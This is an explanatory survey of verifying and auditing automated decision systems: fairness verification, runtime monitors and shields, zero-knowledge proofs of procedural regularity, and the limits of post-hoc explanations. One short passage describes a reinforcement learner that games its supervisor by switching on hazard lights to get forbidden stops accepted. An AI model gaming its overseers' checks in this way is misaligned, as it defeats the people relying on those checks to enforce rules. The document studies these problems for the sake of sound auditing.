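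Bounding methods are faster because they don't look for an exact answer. They start with a range for each input and work out, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain every possible output. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that amounts to

*y* = 1 − 0.1·max(0, *x*₁ + 6*x*₂) − 0.1·max(0, *x*₁ − 6*x*₂),

where *x*₁ lies between 0 and 8 and *x*₂ between −1 and 1. Each of the two sums lies between −6 and 14, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 14, and *y* must be at least 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. This is correct but too cautious. One sum reaches 14 only when *x*₂ is 1 and the other only when *x*₂ is −1, so they never do so together. The true minimum is −0.6.

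Suppose a checker wants to prove that *y* never falls below −1. The claim is true, but the bound of −1.8 is too loose to prove it. She can divide the range of *x*₂ into four equal parts and repeat the calculation for each. The bound is then −0.9 in every part, which completes the proof. Verifiers automate this method, which is called branch and bound. They compute bounds and, wherever these are too loose, split the problem and try again. They can split the range of an input, as here, or treat the two cases of a single ReLU separately.

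If the bounds don't rule out a violation, the verifier may produce a possible example of one. Anyone can check whether the example is a real violation by running the network on it. Most verifiers trade off handling large networks against always reaching an answer. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this trade-off in *E-Globe* by tightening the bounds from both sides. Understanding how a particular network computes its outputs can also shorten a proof.

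Most of this research concerns a different property, local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input don't alter the decision. Fairness concerns pairs of people anywhere in the input range, so the verifier needs two copies of the network. Bounding the difference between the copies' scores directly also helps. If *d* is anywhere between 0 and 10, the bank's two scores range from 0 to 20 and from 0.1 to 20.1. These ranges overlap almost completely, although the scores always differ by exactly 0.1. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split problems by the sign of such differences and solved more problems than methods that split individual units. They still describe verification that compares several runs of a network as "much underexplored".

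### Which networks people have verified for fairness

Kim and colleagues' program computes bounds for both versions of a person, for example male and female, across a whole region of inputs. It certifies the region as fair if both versions are certain to get the same decision, and records it as unfair if they are certain to get different ones. Otherwise it halves the region and repeats, up to a limit. On the bank's model, five halvings would certify 96.9% of the range from 0 to 10. Four more within the remaining part would prove that the model treats the two versions differently for every *d* between about 0.469 and 0.488.

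They tried it on 32 networks trained on four public data sets. The table gives four of the results.

| Prediction and protected attribute | Inputs | Hidden units | Certified fair | Proved unfair | Undecided | Violating pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | 6 | 10,000 | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% | 15 |
| Credit risk, age | 20 | 124 | 99.80% | 0% | 0.19% | 9 |
| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 300 | 87.03% | 0% | 12.96% | 5,135 |
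| Income, sex | 13 | 128 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% | 71,012 |

All 32 networks violated the norm somewhere. A systematic search can add a lot. On the credit-risk network in the table, Fairify found no violation in 30 minutes, while Kim and colleagues' program found nine in just over a second.

The largest network has 10,000 hidden units, but the result is less impressive than the network's size makes it look. For every network trained on the reoffending data, the share of people proved to get unfair treatment equals the number of violating pairs divided by 625. This suggests that the six inputs allow only 625 pairs, in which case a tester could have tried them all. The other three data sets test the method better, because one of them allows more than 435 trillion individuals, far too many to enumerate. However, the largest network trained on these three has only 300 hidden units. Kim and colleagues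 say more splitting would reduce the undecided shares.

Later work has not changed the scale much. *NNV3* (2026) certifies fairness for one person at a time. For 87–89% of people in a sample from US census data, it proved in under a second per person that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the prediction. For networks too large for this analysis, *NNV3* uses a probabilistic method. Ma and colleagues alter unfair networks so that they are provably fair for everyone similar to the people in a chosen set. They also measured an average 93% reduction in unfairness over the whole input space, but do not guarantee it.

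Until recently, the standard file format for neural network verification problems was a poor fit for fairness. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the old format could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. The version released in 2026 can express more complex properties.

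### What can go wrong with a proof

A reported violation is easier to check than a reported proof, because anyone can run the network on the example. In the competition, verifiers get 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they settle disagreements between verifiers by accepting the proof unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. A mistaken proof could therefore go unnoticed if no other verifier found the violation.

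Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny hiring network that uses an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex and 0 to 5 years of experience. This makes 30 pairs of a woman and a man. In exact arithmetic the network treats six pairs unequally, always to the man's disadvantage. In one of these pairs, both applicants have an interview score of 1 and no experience. The woman's output is 0.4, which is positive, so she passes. The man's is

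0.2 × 2.5 − (0.7 − 0.2) = 0,

so he fails. But in the double-precision arithmetic that most programming languages use, 0.7 − 0.2 comes to 0.49999999999999994. His output is then very slightly positive and he passes as well. The pair violates the norm on paper but not on the computer.

The opposite can also happen, so a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't quite cover the running system. The 2026 competition has a category for counterexamples that work only if the checker tolerates an error of up to 0.0001 in the output. The organisers neither penalise these counterexamples nor treat them as refuting a proof. A bank could avoid most of these problems by sending applicants who score very close to the threshold to a loan officer.

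### What computability theory rules out

Kroll and colleagues explain Rice's theorem (1953) as showing that, for any nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, no algorithm can always establish whether a program has that property. This seems to threaten the whole effort to prove compliance.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever grant a benefit to a claimant with more than £3,000 in capital. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and write a second program, Q, that runs P and then, if P finishes, grants every claim. Q would break the capital limit if and only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that in every case.

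The theorem rules out a method that always gives the right answer for every program. It still allows methods that work on some programs or sometimes return "undecided". A trained network with a fixed number of layers belongs to a much simpler class than programs in general, because it performs the same limited number of operations on every input and always finishes. If its units are ReLUs, each one either outputs zero or passes its input through, so there are finitely many combinations of these cases. Each combination is a set of linear inequalities, so a solver will reach an answer if it has enough time.

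For the hospital-visit benefit, a checker with a copy of the network could try every possible claim. There are 52 billion, so at a million claims a second the check would take about 14 hours. If the form had one more entry with 10,000 possible values, it would take about 16 years. Checking a fixed network this way is computable, but it can take too long.

Rice's theorem applies more directly to a system that writes and runs its own programs with no limit on time or memory. Imposing limits makes the question decidable, although there may still be too many cases to check. Kroll and colleagues conclude that developers should design programs from the start so that the important properties are easy to verify.

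### Enforcing a rule on each decision

One such design puts a separate monitor between the system and the outside world. The monitor checks only the current decision, so it doesn't have to predict every decision. Suppose Nadia's bank adds a monitor for its 35% debt limit, and this time the network approves her loan.

1. The network reads her file and proposes "approve".
2. The monitor reads two entries in the same file, an income of €2,000 and payments of €760, and calculates that the payments are 38% of her income.
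3. Since 38% is above the limit, the only permitted decision is "refuse".
4. The monitor replaces "approve" with "refuse" and records both.

If the monitor works properly and every decision passes through it, the bank cannot break the 35% rule, according to the figures in its files. A programmer can verify the monitor's few lines of code far more easily than a network, and the guarantee still holds if the network is retrained. The monitor's record doesn't show why the network's output was to approve the loan. At or below 35%, the rule permits either decision, so the monitor lets everything through, including a refusal based on Nadia's sex.

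The guarantee covers only what the monitor can observe. If Nadia leaves a payment of €120 a month off the form, her file shows €640, or 32%, and the monitor passes a loan that the policy forbids. The monitor also cannot observe what produced a decision, but it can generate some evidence about this. Kroll and colleagues suggest that software could recompute each decision with the applicant's sex changed and confirm that the result is the same.

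In the model with the hidden band, such a monitor would run every application with *a* = 0 and with *a* = 1. It also needs a rule for when the answers differ, such as approving if either run approves. Everybody with at least €450 left then gets the loan, so the norm holds even though nobody has verified or corrected the model. This requires one extra run per decision. The monitor would not detect whether the model inferred *a* from a first name. It would also have difficulty enforcing a cap on the gap between men's and women's refusal rates, because closing the gap would require changing some applicants' decisions because of their sex.

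### Supervising a system that acts

Enforcement is harder for a system that takes one action after another, such as a reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A monitor that blocks such a system's forbidden actions is often called a shield. Checking each action in isolation may not be enough, because a permitted action can lead to a situation in which every option is forbidden. For example, a car that enters a bend too fast may have to either leave the lane or hit the car in front. The shield therefore has to predict where each action can lead, and its guarantee holds only if its model of the environment is right.

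Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes supervisors that judge a learner's behaviour by labels attached to each situation. To apply a ban on stopping on the road, the supervisor needs a label showing whether the vehicle is on a road. If the component that assigns labels mistakes a road for a car park, the supervisor misses the violation. The supervisors report violations to the learner during training so that it learns to avoid them. This method adapts well to complicated surroundings, but it makes violations less likely rather than blocking them. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work.

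Alcaraz also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which the learner games the norms. Suppose a robot taxi may stop on the road if it has broken down, and the supervisor recognises a breakdown only by the hazard lights. The taxi could learn to switch them on whenever it stops to pick up a passenger, and the supervisor would accept every stop.

Another option is to apply the norm when choosing the whole strategy. Makarova and Abbas require a learner to satisfy a formula, for example that it reach its goal and avoid a pit with a probability of at least 0.5. Their algorithm searches for the most rewarding strategy that satisfies the formula, though it may return one that is only better than similar strategies. Here, too, the guarantee depends on a model of the environment, which supplies the probabilities.

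### One fixed rule for everybody

A bank with an excellent monitor could still switch it off for the chairman's friends. Outsiders need evidence that the bank applied the same rule to everyone, but the bank may have good reasons not to publish the rule or its customers' files. Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" for the requirement that all decisions follow one rule, which the decision-maker fixed before knowing whom it would affect.

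Their first tool is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank takes a file *m*, such as its program with all the parameters, and a random number *r*, and calculates a short string *c* from them. It publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. Nobody can work out *m* from *c*. If a court later orders the bank to reveal *m* and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *c*. The bank cannot substitute a different program, because finding another *m* and *r* that give the same *c* is practically impossible.

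A commitment does not prevent the bank from sealing nonsense in the envelope or refusing to open it. A court could punish this afterwards, but a zero-knowledge proof can rule it out from the start. Such a proof convinces somebody that a statement about secret information is true without revealing anything else. The idea dates from 1985. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving that you are of legal age without disclosing your name or birthday.

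A classic protocol shows how this is possible. Vera claims that she can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Paul wants to be sure, but she doesn't want to show him how. They repeat the following steps many times:

1. Vera swaps the three colours around at random and gives Paul a separate commitment to the colour of each country.
2. Paul picks two neighbouring countries.
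3. Vera opens those two commitments only, and Paul checks that the colours differ.

If Vera has no valid colouring, at least one pair of neighbours must match in every round. On a map with 1,000 borders, Paul has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching her each round, so her chance of going undetected for 10,000 rounds is below 1 in 20,000. If she does have a valid colouring, Paul learns nothing about it, because he only ever sees two different colours in a random arrangement. Cryptographers can translate the statement "this program turns this input into this output" into the same kind of colouring problem, though practical systems use faster methods.

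For each decision, the bank can now publish commitments to its rule, the applicant's file and the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that applying that rule to that file gives that outcome. If the commitment to the rule is the same in every case and dates from before the applications, outsiders know that one fixed rule decided them all, without learning the rule or anything in the files.

### The visa lottery

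Every year the diversity visa lottery grants up to 50,000 permanent visas to people from countries that have sent few recent immigrants to the US. A computer puts the applicants from each country in random order, and officials take as many from the top of each list as a formula allows. Some people suspect that the government picks its favourites, and this suspicion can endanger winners whose neighbours take them for American collaborators. In the lottery for 2012, programming errors caused incorrect results.

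Publishing the program would not settle the suspicions. It took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw and get the same result. The government also can't publish the list of applicants, many of whom want their applications kept private.

Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign that works roughly like this:

1. Well before the draw, the State Department publishes a commitment to its program.
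2. It publishes commitments to the data in all the applications.
3. It fixes a seed, a short number from which the program computes all its random choices. The seed could combine a number drawn at a public ceremony with one that the department committed to earlier, so that neither the department nor anybody else controls the result.
4. It runs the draw and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed data and the seed, produces the announced winners.

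The department then cannot rerun the draw until it likes the result, or change the program for a particular applicant. Kroll and colleagues point out that it could still add fictitious entries and give any visas those entries won to people of its choice. Proving that there were no extra entries is difficult, although research on secure electronic voting offers methods.

Procedural regularity is almost all that the norms require of a lottery. Chance decides the outcome, so a losing applicant has no further reason to ask for. The law requires much more of a decision about a benefit or a loan. An agency could commit to a network that wrongly refuses every out-patient's spouse, then prove that it applied the same network to everyone. A fixed rule can even single out one person. Kroll and colleagues note that giving extra weight to a certain postcode, sex and month of birth may be enough to do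 this.

The method works for learned systems because the agency can commit to the parameters without knowing what they mean. The main obstacle is computing time. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, cite a system that proves one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes. At one run per claim, an agency that decided 200,000 claims a year would need about 50,000 hours of computing for the proofs, or six such machines running continuously.

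### Proofs of fairness for private models

Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove compliance with some substantive norms. In the obvious approach, the bank commits to its model, runs it on a public set of files, and proves that the approval rates for two groups differ by no more than some limit. This proves compliance only on those files. Whether it is also evidence about new applicants depends on how the files and the model are related.

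The sampling bound for random tests applies only if the test files are a random sample of the relevant population and had no influence on the model. If an auditor publishes 1,000 test files first, the bank could train a network that treats only those files evenly. The proof would be correct, but it would not show how the network treats anyone else. An honest developer can also break the second condition by adjusting a model until it passes on the same files. It is safest for the bank to commit to the model before the auditor draws the files.

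Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, deal with two ways to cheat. In data forging, a company assembles an easy data set on which its model looks fair. In model switching, it shows the auditor one model and uses another on its clients. Their system has three phases:

1. The company adjusts its model to be fair on a private data set, commits to the result, and proves that the gap between the groups on those data is within a public limit.
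2. It answers clients' queries. Clients also give the auditor commitments to their queries, so that the company can't alter the records later.
3. In the audit, the company proves that a sample of its answers came from the committed model and that the gap among its actual clients is within the limit.

The first proof is not independent evidence, because the company fitted the model to the same data and may have forged it. The certificate is useful because of the third phase, which covers the people the company actually served, so nobody has to generalize from a test set to clients. But the auditor checks only a sample of answers, so a company that switched models for a few clients might go undetected.

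Postponing the slow proofs until the audit makes the system much faster for clients. They wait about 0.23 seconds longer, compared with about four minutes in an earlier system that proved the fairness of each answer on the spot for a network with 130 parameters. The audit takes under ten seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. A refused client learns that the company's approval rates are close together, but not why she was refused.

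Zhang and colleagues' system, FairZK, needs no test files. It uses the model's weights and population statistics of the kind a census office might publish to prove a limit on the gap. For each input, these statistics are the difference between the two groups' averages and the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average.

For a score that is a weighted sum, the calculation is easy. If the groups' averages differ by 0.1 on an input with a weight of 0.5 and by 0.3 on an input with a weight of 0.2, their average scores differ by at most 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. In a deep network, the differences pass through several layers, so the bound uses each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a difference.

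FairZK proved such a bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues estimate to be about 10,000 times faster than earlier systems. It can handle far larger networks than Kim and colleagues' program because it calculates one bound on an average instead of searching for individual violations. The bound holds for any group of people who fit the statistics, but loan applicants may differ from the general population in the census. The bound can also be well above the true gap, so a bank with a fair model may be unable to prove that the model is fair.

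Another weakness is that the bound limits the gap between the groups' average outputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues equate this with the gap in favourable decisions, which is right if the bank gives an applicant with an output of 0.49 a 49% chance of approval. But most banks would approve everyone above a cut-off. If every woman scored 0.49, every man scored 0.51 and the cut-off was 0.5, the gap in average outputs would be only 0.02, but the bank would approve all the men and none of the women.

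## What post-hoc explanation methods add to a check

American lenders already have to give reasons when they refuse someone credit, and researchers at one large bank have designed a program to choose those reasons. An auditor who gets an explanation with every decision might need fewer decisions to finish a check, or might learn something that no number of decisions would reveal. Most such explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the system is trained.

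### What each method returns

Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a risk score of 60 or more, the average score is 40, and a borrower scores 62. The main post-hoc methods would give different explanations of her refusal.

| Method | What it returns | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes with each input, starting from this case | Another €100 of monthly payments adds 3 points |
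| SHAP | Each input's share of the gap between this score and the average | Debts +15, short credit history +9, income −2 |
| Anchor | A rule that this case satisfies, and how often cases satisfying it get the same decision | The bank refuses 97% of people with payments above 30% of income and under two years' credit history |
| Counterfactual | The closest case with a different decision | With payments €70 lower, she would have got the loan |
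| Decision path | The tests that a decision tree applied to the case, in order | Payments above 30%: yes. History under two years: yes. Refuse |
| Sufficient reason | A set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are, with none to spare | Her payments and her credit history |

Feature attributions, such as gradients and SHAP values, assign a number to each input. LIME, another attribution method, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the case and returns the weights.

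Some of these explanations depend only on which inputs get which decisions. System B allows women an extra 50 pence of capital and System A does not, but the two make the same decision on every whole-pound claim. They therefore have the same counterfactuals, anchors and sufficient reasons on those claims. Such explanations can save an auditor work, but they cannot determine whether a system complies with a norm if the full table of its outputs does not.

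Gradients and SHAP values can reveal more, because developers usually compute them from the score behind the decision. B's score is 0.5 higher for a woman than for a man with the same capital, so an attribution could show that the score depends on sex. It would still miss a system that adds the 50 pence and subtracts it again before producing the score. A decision path records the steps a tree takes, so it can show that the tree tested a claimant's sex even if both branches led to the same decision.

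### How many queries an explanation saves

In *XAudit*, Yadav and colleagues work out how much explanations help an auditor who wants to know whether any decision depends on a particular feature. She knows the kind of model but not its parameters, and the developer truthfully answers each query with a decision and an explanation.

Without explanations, she can test random pairs of cases that differ only in that feature. By the same arithmetic as for random claims, she needs about 3,000 pairs to be 95% sure of finding a difference that affects one pair in a thousand.

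If the model is a linear classifier, a single counterfactual is enough. Take a model with the weights (2, 0, −1), which approves an applicant if 2*x*₁ + 0*x*₂ − *x*₃ is above zero. An applicant with the values (3, 5, 1) scores 5. The auditor doesn't know the weights, but asks for the nearest point on the boundary between approval and refusal, which is (1, 5, 2). Subtracting it from the applicant's values gives

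(3, 5, 1) − (1, 5, 2) = (2, 0, −1).

The shortest path to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The second feature stays at 5, so its weight is zero and it doesn't affect the decision for any applicant. If its weight were 0.1, its value at the nearest boundary point would be 4.89.

So one answer establishes something about every possible pair, with no risk of error. But this works only if the answer is the nearest point by Euclidean distance. Programs that advise applicants are often built to change as few features as possible, and one could return (0.5, 5, 1), which is also on the boundary. An auditor who read that answer in the same way would wrongly conclude that the third feature doesn't matter either.

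Anchors help much less in the worst case. For a linear classifier without a constant term, doubling all of an applicant's values doubles the score and leaves the decision unchanged. A developer could truthfully return an anchor that covers only such multiples, like (6, 10, 2) and (9, 15, 3). The auditor learns nothing new from it, so she has to estimate all the weights, and the number of queries grows with the number of features. In experiments on US income data, more typical anchors cut the number of queries needed to estimate a linear model's weights to a given accuracy by more than half.

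For decision trees, the auditor can use each path to choose her next query. If the path includes no test of sex, she changes one of the facts the tree tested so that her next query follows a branch she hasn't seen. In the worst case this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the averages were far lower. A tree with 1,158 nodes trained on the income data took 10 queries, compared with 160 for random testing. On credit-default data, a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries, compared with 905 for random testing.

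Yadav and colleagues stop when sex appears on a path and conclude that decisions depend on it, but the path shows only that the tree tests sex. That violates a norm that forbids any use of sex. If the norm is about outputs, the auditor should also look for two claimants who differ only in sex and get different decisions, because the test may not affect any decision.

### What the auditor has to know already

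The auditor learned so much from the single counterfactual because they knew that the model was linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how the value of an explanation depends on such background knowledge.

Let *F* be the set of functions that the model might be, as far as the auditor knows. Once she learns the model's output for a case *x*₀, only the functions in *F* that give that output remain possible, and these form the set *F*-predict. If she then gets an explanation, the functions that fit both the output and the explanation form the set *F*-explain. The explanation is informative if, on a large enough random sample of other cases, *F*-explain has some chance of allowing fewer combinations of outputs than *F*-predict. Otherwise, every combination of outputs that was possible on the sample before the explanation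 is still possible after it.

If *F* contains only linear functions, no explanation can be more informative than a gradient. For example, only one linear function has an output of 5 and a gradient of (2, 0, −1) at (3, 5, 1). But if the auditor knows only that the model is within a tiny distance of some linear function and may have small ripples, any gradient at *x*₀ could come from a ripple, so it rules out nothing about the outputs elsewhere.

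The same contrast holds for the other methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any polynomial, or any smooth function with a limited slope | A function whose slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
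| Anchor without exceptions | | A tree of any depth |
| Some case with a different decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| The closest case with a different decision | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A very deep tree is flexible enough to give any outputs on a finite sample and also produce a required SHAP value. For the same reason, when one explanation from the middle column is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. For anchors, Günther and colleagues prove this for rules that do not overlap.

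The closest counterfactual avoids the problem because it covers a whole region. If (1, 5, 2) is the closest point to (3, 5, 1) where the decision changes, everyone at a smaller distance from (3, 5, 1) gets the same decision as the person at (3, 5, 1). But software usually finds counterfactuals by heuristic search, which doesn't guarantee that they are the closest.

Yadav and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with this one. An auditor who knows that the model is linear can work out from (1, 5, 2) that the second feature never matters. If she knows only that the model is continuous, she learns that it approves everyone within about 2.2 of this applicant, but the second feature could still decide the outcome for anyone else.

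"Uninformative" is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the definition covers only what an auditor can exclude with certainty. If the model could be any tree, finding no violation in three thousand random claims also leaves every outcome possible on the remaining claims, but it is still good evidence that violations are rare. Günther and colleagues leave to later research whether many explanations could provide similar statistical evidence.

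A developer can make explanations more useful by also disclosing how complicated the model is. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a score above zero and shows that its scores never change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance. If a counterfactual has a score of 0.2, the auditor knows that everyone less than 0.4 away from it also gets the loan.

### An attribution near zero

A feature can change a decision even when its SHAP value is nearly zero, though people often take such a value to mean that the feature made no difference. Suppose a network for the hospital-visit benefit approves only women married to out-patients and men married to in-patients. Half of the claimants are women, and one in a hundred of either sex is married to an out-patient. When the network approves a woman whose husband is an out-patient, the SHAP value for her sex is nearly zero, but the network would have refused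 a man with the same file.

SHAP starts from the average approval rate, which is 50%, and fills in her facts one at a time in every possible order.

- With sex first, the rate falls from 50% to 1%, because the network approves only 1% of women. Adding the type of patient raises it to 100%.
- With the type of patient first, the rate stays at 50%. Adding sex raises it to 100%.

Sex changed the rate by −49 percentage points in one order and by +50 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5 points. The type of patient gets the other 49.5. An auditor who relied on these values would conclude that sex hardly mattered, although two queries to the network would have shown that changing the entry for sex alone reverses the decision.

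Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

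Suppose an auditor uses such attributions to decide whether a model depends on a feature near a given case. Her sensitivity is the lowest probability with which she flags a model that does, and her specificity is the lowest probability with which she clears a model that doesn't. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If an auditor using attributions is guaranteed to flag a dependent model at least 80% of the time, she can be guaranteed to clear a non-dependent model at most 20% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the attributions and flagging 80% of models at random. The proof shows that a rich enough class of models contains a model with any given combination of attribution and behaviour near the case.

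The theorem applies to classes of models that include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do, but not to linear models. It also requires features with many possible values, so it doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no entry like sex, though the example shows that SHAP can mislead there too. The theorem is a worst-case result, and explanations might be more reliable for real networks than for the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did on images.

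One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. To check a ban on using a protected attribute, one changes the attribute and compares the decisions, which is an ordinary test. A feature attribution can still suggest which features to test first.

### Checking the explanations themselves

An auditor also needs some assurance that the explanations are correct. A company with an interest in the outcome may give misleading explanations, and even an honest company may use a method that works badly on its model.

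Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who has a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, much like a decision log. They treat an explanation as a region around a case together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. Anchors, gradients and LIME fit this description, but SHAP does not. To find out how often the rule is wrong, the auditor needs several cases from the region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, she needs roughly 1/λ cases in total.

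These shares can be tiny. In one example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model treats the middle sphere differently from the other two. A linear rule for a case on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the region it covers or covers at most 3^(1−*k*) of the population, where *k* is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in such settings, users who pool their decisions and explanations can never verify the explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

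Black-box access already removes much of this difficulty, because the auditor can invent cases inside the region. By a standard bound that Yadav and colleagues use, about 740 random cases from an anchor's region are enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, but this checks only one explanation. They point out that an auditor who distrusts the developer is better off testing random pairs and ignoring the anchors, since checking an anchor precisely enough takes more queries than the test it was meant to replace. One query can confirm that a counterfactual changes the decision, but showing that no closer point would also change it is as hard as proving local robustness.

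### When an explanation is a proof

Sufficient reasons, by contrast, support exact conclusions about whether a protected attribute matters. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) give the example of a college that admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of four other conditions: they have applied before, have high grades, have work experience or come from a rich hometown. Coming from a rich hometown is the protected attribute.

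Susan passed the exam. She is a first-time applicant with high grades and no work experience, and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two sufficient reasons:

1. she passed the exam and has high grades;
2. she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

Each pair of facts guarantees admission whatever the rest of the file contains, and neither fact is enough alone.

In this theory, a decision is biased if changing only protected facts could reverse it, and a classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) relates both kinds of bias to a decision's sufficient reasons. If all of them contain a protected fact, the decision is biased. If only some do, the decision is not biased but the classifier is.

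The argument is short when every fact is a yes or a no. Susan's first reason guarantees her admission and contains no protected facts, so changing her hometown could not reverse the decision. If she had no such reason, her unprotected facts would not be enough to guarantee admission, and some change to the protected ones would lead to a refusal. Her second reason needs both the passed exam and the rich hometown. Passing the exam is therefore not enough by itself, which means the college would refuse some applicant who passed. If that applicant came from a rich hometown instead, the second reason would apply and the college would admit them. So the college treats two applicants differently even though they differ only in hometown.

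If a sufficient reason for one admission includes a protected fact, an auditor can prove that the college is biased against other people, even if that admission was unbiased. Querying the system twice about Susan, changing only her hometown, could not show this because the decision stays the same. The absence of a protected fact proves less. For an applicant who has high grades but failed the exam, the only sufficient reason for refusal is the failed exam, so an auditor could not tell from it that hometown ever matters.

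The reasons are hard to find. To confirm that the exam and high grades are sufficient, someone has to check that no combination of the other three facts leads to a refusal. Three facts have only 8 combinations, but 30 would have over a billion. A decision can also have a very large number of reasons. If a system approves anyone with at least 11 favourable facts out of 21, an applicant with all 21 has 352,716 sufficient reasons.

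Darwiche and Hirth avoid listing them by first converting the classifier into a logical circuit that gives the same outputs and makes such questions easy to answer. This works for some Bayesian networks and some kinds of neural network. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends the approach to describe all the biased decisions a classifier can make. The conversion requires the model's parameters and can take too much computation for a large model.

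### Models that people can read directly

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted in Günther et al.). She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, while any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which. She concludes that developers should instead use models that people can read, such as short lists of rules.

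One of her examples is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as the commercial program COMPAS. Anyone who reads it can see that it uses sex, so a court that may not use sex would know to reject it without an audit.

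The usual defence of post-hoc methods is that they work with any model, so developers do not have to give up accuracy. Rudin replies that for tables of meaningful data there is usually little accuracy to lose. Yadav and colleagues' decision trees, which they trained for another purpose, give her some support on income data, where a tree with 188 nodes was 85.1% accurate and one with 1,158 nodes was 84.6% accurate. Their trees for forest cover data give some support to the other side, since growing the tree from 119 nodes to 4,196 raised accuracy from 77.9% to 87.4%. Nobody can understand a tree with 4,196 nodes by reading it, so choosing a readable type of model is not enough.

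Her argument that explanations must be wrong somewhere also concerns only explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual is a claim about two cases, and it can be completely true. Günther and colleagues' results support her more than this reply suggests, because most users also want to draw conclusions about other cases, which requires knowing that the model is fairly simple. But knowing a limit on a tree's depth or a function's slope may be enough, and a model can meet such a limit without being readable.

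When a norm forbids using a fact, a readable model has a clear advantage because the checker can look for that fact in the model's rules. She still has to decide whether something else in the rules, such as a postcode, is a proxy for it.

### Contesting one decision

A refused borrower usually wants to know whether the bank was wrong about her, rather than how its model treats borrowers in general. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations cannot establish whether the bank was wrong. They count a decision as wrong by the bank's own standards if the borrower would have repaid, or if her true chance of repaying, given the facts the bank considers, was high enough for a loan.

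Suppose a counterfactual shows that Nadia would have got the loan if her payments had been €1 lower. She may object that she and an applicant with those slightly lower payments should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant rather than rejecting Nadia. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and anchors. Even when people are right about how a good model should behave, an explanation that conflicts with their expectations shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the case.

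They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision.

- Equally good models disagree about her. If a bank could just as well have chosen any of ten models, and six refuse her while four approve, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong.
- The bank has incorrect data. If it recorded a debt that she has already repaid, she can have the model run again with the right figure.
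- There is relevant evidence that the model doesn't take into account, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The first two require further runs of a model, and the third requires a person who is willing to look at the new evidence.

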